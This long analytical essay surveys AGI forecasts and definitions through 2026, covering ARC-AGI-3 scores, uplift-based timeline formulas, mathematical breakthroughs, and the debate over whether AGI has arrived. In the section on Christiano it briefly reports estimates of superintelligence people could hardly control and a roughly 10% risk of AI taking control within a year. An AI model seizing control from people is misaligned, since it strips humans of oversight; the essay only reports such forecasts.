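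The result also has no deadline, so it isn't a forecast. Someone could say that scaling will fail and still expect researchers to find the missing idea within two years. AAAI (2025) describes the respondents as 67% academic and about 20% students. They chose which topics to answer questions on, with 31% choosing robotics and just over 55% choosing reasoning. If the share for AGI was between those two, the 76% is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people. Marcus's view was popular among those who chose reasoning, 61.8% of whom thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

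### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of Chollet's test, released in 2026, comes closest to testing these diagnoses directly. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. An AI's score depends on whether it finishes and, because Chollet's theory is about learning from little experience, on how few actions it needs.

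Buntz reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026) that every leading system scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2%, and on 3 September 2026 ARC Prize announced that Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up.

In the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the record when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort:

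| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra scored about 98% even at low effort when its reasoning state was kept, but no more than 62.7% at any effort level without it. Its lower scores in the standard set-up therefore came mostly from losing what it had already worked out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% and says the model "saturates" the test. Keeping the reasoning state arguably allows a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after each move. But ARC Prize also has reason to keep the standard set-up, which treats every company's model alike, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way.

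Astra also learned efficiently. At maximum effort and with its reasoning state kept, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

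ARC Prize said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. Real work often has none of these features. The test was meant to expose something people find easy and machines couldn't do, so a low score was good evidence that a system was not an AGI, but a high score shows only that the system no longer has this weakness.

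The result counts most against the claim that language models can't learn unfamiliar rules from little experience. It counts less against Marcus, who doubts that the ability is robust outside such games. It does little to weaken LeCun's argument, because a game with exact rules on a small grid is the sort of predictable world he thinks these models can handle. It doesn't rebut Sutton's argument either, since Astra carried its discoveries from move to move as notes and saved reasoning, not by changing its weights.

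### Memory, continual learning and robots in late 2026

In March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel listed weaknesses of AI systems in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events, causal reasoning and understanding physical reality. Progress since then has been uneven. Agents that rewrite programs of half a million lines can clearly plan, at least in software. Astra worked out causes and effects in the ARC games.

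Memory has improved within a single job, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Across jobs, an agent can save notes and look them up later, which is enough to remember a customer's name or a formatting rule. Notes work less well for skills, because much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down. They also grow until the agent has to leave something out. Commercial models still don't normally have continual learning in Sutton's sense, where a system in use gets steadily better at its work without its developer retraining it.

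Robots are further behind. LeCun pointed out in Seoul that nobody has built a robot that can do a job without training for it, or a car that can drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice. Driverless taxis do carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen. Part of the difficulty is that somebody has to collect records of robots handling objects, whereas the internet supplied text almost free. Simulation doesn't fully solve this, because a simulated kitchen differs from a real one in ways that can make a robot fail. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes one computer scientist who turned to physical AI after eight years of studying language models, when he felt he was reaching a dead end. In its chapter on robotics, however, the AAAI panel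 found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level performance, and thought researchers might already have some or most of the parts.

### Whether the missing pieces keep arriving

Optimists reply that critics have named missing ingredients before, and that developers supplied them through more training or better tools. Language models were bad at arithmetic until developers let them run programs, and bad at multi-step reasoning until developers used reinforcement learning to train them to work through problems. Astra's results add the exploration of unfamiliar games to the list. Optimists expect continual learning and physical skill to follow in the same way.

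This record is a good reason to doubt claims that language models will never do some particular thing. It is weaker evidence that the remaining gaps will close, because developers closed the easiest ones first. In programming, mathematics and games, a computer can check the result immediately, so a model can practise millions of times. A robot can't practise handling real dishes that many times, and nobody can quickly check whether an agent has become a better colleague over six months.

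The optimists' examples also partly support the critics. Training models to reason was a new method, and it achieved what size alone had not. Both sides could be right if AGI needs further ideas and researchers find them quickly. Greenblatt estimated that very large breakthroughs happen about once in ten years. If they come at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next five years is 1 − e^(−5/10), or about 39%, and the chance of at least two is about 9%. If AI doubles the pace of research, these rise to 63% and 26%. The calculation is crude, since a breakthrough might not be the one AGI needs, and developers would need time to use it. But it shows that critics can't justify a very low probability just by arguing that something is missing. They also have to argue that several things are missing, or that the missing one is unusually hard to find.

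The lack of general physical skill is the oldest of the present gaps. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute began work in 1966 on Shakey, a robot that could plan its way around specially prepared rooms and push blocks. Sixty years later, no robot can do the ordinary physical work of a person in an unfamiliar house. This gap matters a great deal for HLMI and transformative AGI, which include physical work, but much less for a superhuman AI researcher or for AGI defined without physical work. For those targets, the oldest gap is continual learning, which has been a known problem for neural networks since at least 1989. How much it delays them depends on whether good notes, long memory within a job and frequent retraining can replace most of what a person gains by learning from experience.

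## The case that it will probably arrive within a few years

Most people who expect human-level AI soon think AI will take over AI research first, since that work needs no robots and researchers can measure many of its results. Many copies of such an AI could then search for whatever present methods lack, so developers would not have to close the remaining gaps one at a time. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind, along with its calculations, so readers can change the numbers and see how the forecasts change.

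### How much AI speeds up coding

In August 2026 the group's favourite method was based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. At 2x, an engineer does two days' work in one. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses this method to forecast when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An automated coder is easier to build than a superhuman AI researcher, which must also be good at choosing what to work on.

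The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so subtracting one leaves only what AI adds. If u is the present uplift, d is the doubling time in months, and U is the uplift at which AI can do all the coding, then

months to go = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

where the logarithm is the number of doublings needed. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20x. What AI adds must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The uplift would be 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

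The evidence for the first two numbers is thin. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, average reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. METR had measured an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study.

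These calculations all keep the 20x threshold and start from August 2026:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months to go | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| 1.2x | 8 months | 53 | January 2031 |

Starting from 1.2x delays the date by about a year, and so does a doubling time of 8 months. The threshold matters less, since raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months. Even the most pessimistic row gives a date about four years away, so someone who expects a much longer wait has to doubt that growth will stay exponential. Growth might fall short of exponential if the last coding tasks are much harder than the rest. The group's full model assumes the opposite, that the doubling time shortens as AI takes over more of the work.

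The group also used two other methods. One extends METR's time horizons, the lengths of task that AI can complete, but nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would need to manage. The other uses revenue. The leading AI company's yearly revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on an index of ability, so the group extended that curve to the revenue it guessed a company would have once it had an automated coder. If that were ten times present revenue (an invented figure), a company would reach it in 15 months if its revenue grew sixfold a year, or 25 months if it grew threefold. Revenue has the advantage that customers pay for useful work, not test scores, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company devotes to its customers.

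The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. But Kokotajlo had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admitted that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. The members' final median dates for an automated coder were further apart: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

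### Six dates for a superhuman AI researcher

By 10 November the authors all thought a superhuman AI researcher, the harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had raised overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%.

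Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x requires much more than a 1.7x uplift in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why by working backwards from a doubling of overall progress. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate of the uplift needed to about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally reported 12x.

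The November update used six methods:

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's recent rate of improvement, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does at each level of independence | Late 2027 |
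| Uplift per point | The growing amount of uplift that comes with each point on the ability index | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson | The feedback from AI that improves AI | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated futures that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method divides the gap in taste between AI and the best human researchers by the rate at which AI is improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI is 40 points behind on some scale of taste and gains 40 points a year. It would catch up in a year, or in nine months if it were really only 30 points behind. The forecast doesn't require AI to speed up its own development any more than it already has, but it is sensitive to AI's current level, which is hard to measure. In August, Halstead cited preliminary, unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus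 5 matched human experts, but only on research tasks with checkable answers.

For the last method, the group kept only the runs of its model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. These runs usually start with AI's research taste equal to a median researcher's, and they include further speed-up from automation, so they give the earliest date. When the group also required the speed-up to have been 1.2x in May, the date moved later. Filtering finds the inputs that best fit the new evidence, but it can't correct other errors in the model. The group reached no firm conclusion about why its August forecast was wrong.

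### Why the agreement counts for less

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but they aren't independent. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and the group used the filtered model to decide which inputs to the method were plausible. Both depend on METR's estimate. The labour-uplift method and the December version of uplift per point depend on self-reports from Anthropic's staff, while the July version assumes that AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. The date from Davidson's toy model holds only if AI's improvement of AI is self-reinforcing. The automation levels are the most independent evidence, but they too come from Anthropic. If Anthropic is unusual, or has misjudged how much AI helps it, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

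Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the staff's reports are much too high. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and explained them with a 7x uplift. But on the same model, a company with that uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies an uplift of only about 1.3x.

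The OpenAI figure is probably too low for this purpose, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for programming and the uplift compared with having no AI must be larger. Still, the answer to one survey question can move the forecast by more than two years. In the August formula, with a doubling time of 5 months, an uplift of 12x leaves about 4 months until an automated coder, and 1.3x leaves about 30. This comparison is rough, because the formula covers only coding and the reports cover research work more broadly.

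### From AI research to every other field

The forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 depends on a further step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at nearly everything. Suppose the superhuman AI researcher has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI has a 50% chance. If the researcher has to come first and does arrive in 2027, the chance that top-expert-dominating AI follows before the year ends is 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or 67%. The forecast therefore makes sense only if the step is expected to take months, not years.

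Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence doesn't bear on this step, because it concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect a long wait often think progress in other fields will depend on collecting data in those fields, and faster research on algorithms may not replace that data. Davidson, whose base-rate model gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects the automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raises his estimate of the chance of runaway improvement afterwards, which he calls "far from inevitable". Researchers might run short of computing power for experiments, or some better algorithms might work only in systems larger than anyone can yet train.

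The forecast also assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, so anyone who thinks a slowdown likely should give a lower figure.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view mainly by watching AI do mathematics. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible.

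He recalls that language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve hardly any high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that nobody had seriously tried. In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In 88 hours, OpenAI's agents proved that it doesn't always, because a smooth outside force can drive speeds to infinity.

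Live Science reported that about 10,000 agents took part, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. A computer has checked that the proof is correct, so the dispute affects only how much of the idea came from the machines. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with much help from AI, that needs no outside force.

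In October OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles in every dimension the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

These problems had defeated the best mathematicians for decades, so AI can't have solved them just by repeating what people had already written. But people had posed all of them. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

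### Why checking matters

Patel thinks AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. A proof gives mathematicians only part of the understanding they want, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work. Much of their progress has come from combining known ideas and trying many variations. For example, many researchers had already recognized that attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, was valuable before a 2017 paper built a whole system around it. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have invented that system two years earlier.

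Checking answers lets a machine succeed by trying many times. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success. About ten of 10,000 attempts will succeed, and a perfect checker will find them. Without a checker, an attempt picked at random still has only a 0.1% chance of being right. If the checker lets through 1% of the failures, it will pass about 100 bad answers along with the ten good ones, so an answer that passes has only a 9% chance of being right.

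A computer can check a formal proof almost perfectly, using little computing power. AI research lies somewhere in between. A company can measure how well a new model predicts text it has never seen, but each test uses computing power, and a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. People can also choose the wrong measure. One critic told Patel that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague aims into measures that a machine can't satisfy by cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies by listing several measures that should be hard to cheat on, such as how quickly a system masters a new video game. He also notes that reasoning models, which researchers developed on high-school mathematics and simple programming, then proved useful in many other fields.

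Patel says that present models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. His argument depends on models doing AI research, not on skill at mathematics carrying over directly to ordinary jobs. He expects them to get good at that research, and then to make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. A sceptic can reply that the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 didn't produce a video editor, so the same amount again might not either. Patel thinks it would, because better learning methods improve nearly every ability at once.

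Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can complete software tasks about 20 times as long as it can on METR's standard tests when the results are easy and cheap to check, but only a half or a third as long when the tasks are ordinary work inside AI companies. Together, these estimates imply that AI can now handle checkable programming tasks some 40 to 60 times as long as the ordinary AI company tasks it can handle. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI will soon do the checkable parts of AI research, but much weaker evidence about the rest, or about jobs where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was good.

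### Christiano's one in three

In 2016, Paul Christiano gave prosaic AGI a better than 10% chance of being possible. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In an interview published on 16 November, Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he spoke as a private citizen and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He meant systems that are much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. The 10% in the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is his separate, rough estimate of the risk that AI takes control from people within that year.

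Constantin reports that Christiano changed his view because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. His main short-term worry, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is that companies are automating AI development, which could rapidly increase the amount and quality of their research. He also expects a superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience, so it wouldn't need to have practised every job beforehand. This is his answer to people who think that a system trained in a data centre would be helpless outside it.

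Christiano, Patel and the AI Futures Project based their forecasts partly on the same evidence. All three cite METR's assessment, and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel with his essay. None of the three forecasts cheap robots, so their figures don't apply to HLMI or transformative AGI.

Mowshowitz accepts the direction of these changes but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also thinks the changes should have come months earlier, because the companies had already described how fast their work was going. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

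## The case that it is already here

Some people think the machine intelligence that forecasters are predicting already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued this in a 2023 Noema article, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the language models of the day with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Today's computers are far faster, more reliable and easier to use, but ENIAC was already general, because its operators could program it for many kinds of calculation. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected later AI to improve on the first large language models in the same way.

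A general-purpose computer can carry out any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. But nobody has shown anything similar for intelligence, and giving a language model more time doesn't guarantee that it will manage a given job. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran noted that Turing had a clear idea of universality for computers but might not have applied it to intelligence.

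### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist published the best-known version of the case as a commentary in the journal *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer their own question with a yes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of mental ability. There is no sharp line, but people clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't.
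2. No individual person knows everything or can do every mental task, so general intelligence can't require perfection or complete coverage. It also doesn't require a human-like brain, or abilities beyond those of people.
3. People judge one another's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, since they can't look inside each other's heads. The same standard should apply to machines.
4. Current language models provide more evidence of this kind than most people do.
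5. If individual people have general intelligence, then so do current language models.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a study at the university's San Diego campus, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the real people. The next tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

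The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because the same evidence can support different conclusions about a person and a machine. An examiner can pass a learner driver after forty minutes on the road because people who drive well for that long nearly always have the other abilities driving needs, such as recognising a child in a Halloween costume, but a machine that drove the same route equally well might lack them. Likewise, a person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation and learn a new office routine, but a language model with the same medal may be unable to do either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to keep combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in people. If they are right, a fair comparison needs more tests for machines than for people.

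### A body, goals and efficient learning

Chen and colleagues reply to many objections, including that general intelligence needs a body. They answer that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking lost none of his intelligence when he could interact almost only through text and synthesised speech. The philosopher Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that this conflicts with their starting point, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, the alien can't do them. Chen and colleagues could exclude such tasks from their definition, but we would learn nothing about language models from that choice.

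Others object that language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent without being autonomous. Will Conner, another commenter, thought this argument too hasty, because *general* intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations and adapting to what happens. For example, an oracle might know how to run a company but be unable to do it.

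Language models also need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. This is a good answer if the question is how well a system performs now, but not if the system has to do work nobody has trained it for, where the speed of learning is part of the ability. Chen and colleagues respond more briefly to the objection that models make false statements, pointing out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. Critics on Daily Nous replied that an expert can often tell you which of their answers are unreliable, while a model's errors are harder to predict.

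### Whether behaviour is enough

A deeper disagreement is about the third step. On Daily Nous, the philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample involving an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that only looked up replies would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin concludes that we should consider both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it. Similarly, a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but should look harder after learning that many people are making convincing imitations.

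Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, adds that engineers know how language models work. They built the models to predict the next piece of text, and Vannacci thinks that this explains the models' behaviour without reference to understanding, and that no such explanation is available for people. But this standard seems to exclude every possible machine, since a machine's behaviour always has some mechanical explanation. It would also mean that people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. And although engineers know how the models were trained, what the trained networks do inside is still largely unexplained.

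Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that the definition of intelligence in *Nature* is circular, because it refers to "cognitive" tasks without explaining "cognitive". He also thinks it is too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellow metal, which a miner couldn't use to show that his find isn't pyrite. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another, while computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic, which can't become real magic however good the tricks get.

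But unlike a conjuror who only pretends to saw someone in half, a machine that "simulates" proving a theorem produces a real result, a valid proof. One reader of Feser's blog similarly argued that machines able to do any human job would have massive consequences whether or not they were really intelligent. Most forecasts in this field concern the work that machines will do, so they would be unaffected even if Feser and Maudlin were entirely right about what intelligence is.

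Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that it is circular to build a system to pass certain tests and then judge it by the same tests. The objection is strong for conversation, where sounding thoughtful can be enough to pass, but weaker for programming. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

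### Whether the behaviour is there

Another reply in *Nature* came from the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on tests doesn't establish flexible competence in new situations, which is what AGI originally meant. It cites an experiment in which pigeons trained to pick out photographs containing people could do the same with photographs they had never seen, though nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

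They also describe a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer. In this case the difference in method does change behaviour, and a test could detect it.

Part of their case is now weaker. They said that language models struggled with long chains of reasoning, and that the models' solutions to Erdős problems mostly recombined known techniques. The proofs of autumn 2026 are much stronger evidence of sustained work on hard, unsolved problems. The proofs don't settle their doubts about persistent goals, or about reliability when conditions change, because those doubts concern different abilities.

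### Brockman and Huang

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, seven months after the *Nature* commentary. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told a press briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created. On 6 September Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

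*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that a journalist asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He answered that AGI no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a guiding idea for the company's mission. Declaring AGI had contractual consequences under an earlier version of the agreement, but the companies replaced that clause with a fixed term. Brockman could therefore say that AGI was here without contractual consequences, which makes his statement less informative than it would once have been.

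OpenAI has published definitions of AGI that Brockman could have used. Its charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and the company has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this phrase doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

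The Huxiu article argues that the controversy shows that AGI hasn't arrived, because nobody would dispute a threshold that a machine had really crossed. But people who agree about everything Astra can do may still disagree about where the threshold is.

### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra with tests proposed over several decades. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or standard of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted test.

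Astra's clearest success was on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which it nearly completed when it could keep its earlier reasoning. The society also lists results that OpenAI reported:

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks | 59.3% |
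| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a text command line | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

These figures show that Astra left many tasks undone even in OpenAI's own tests. They are percentages of different sets of tasks, so they can't show that Astra is more than twice as good at mathematics as at business. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers also thought the record scores depended on heavy optimisation of the prompts.

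The society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. In the imitation game, a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. This test made more sense for programs that people wrote line by line. The designers of a neural network usually can't trace how it produced a particular answer, so a system could pass without doing anything impressive.

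Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The society's survey includes Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. It also includes ten tasks chosen by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality.

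The society also points out that a list of the best results from several systems can look like the abilities of one general system that nobody has built. For example, according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. So the proof is evidence of what AI can do, but not evidence that Astra could have found it alone.

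### DeepMind's levels

One way to avoid a yes-or-no answer is to grade systems. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how general it is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, summarises the levels, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives the exact wording of the lower thresholds:

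| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A narrow system can rank high. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. The chatbots of 2023 and 2024 were general but only Emerging. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, that a 2025 update of DeepMind's paper kept AI at the Emerging level.

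A general system's level depends heavily on how many tasks it must do well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model attempts a hundred kinds of non-physical work. It matches unskilled people on 95 of them, the median skilled adult on 70, the 90th percentile on 55 and the 99th percentile on 30. The model is an Expert AGI if "general" means more than half of the tasks, Competent if it means at least two-thirds, and only Emerging if it means at least nine-tenths. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the scale for treating generality as all or nothing, and propose adding five grades of breadth.

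On this scale Astra is at least an Emerging AGI. Its mathematics would rank far higher, and its use of a computer has probably closed some of the gaps on Todd's list, such as simple web navigation. The list also included managing projects that last more than a couple of days, dealing with people who are trying to cheat the system, and learning from long experience. Deciding whether Astra is Competent overall would take measurements against skilled adults, and most of them don't exist. Google DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare machines with people robustly.

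### A profile of ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored 57% on the paper's scale, which covers ten abilities and excludes physical skills. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system that scores all hundred counts as an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
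|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge, fluently and without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
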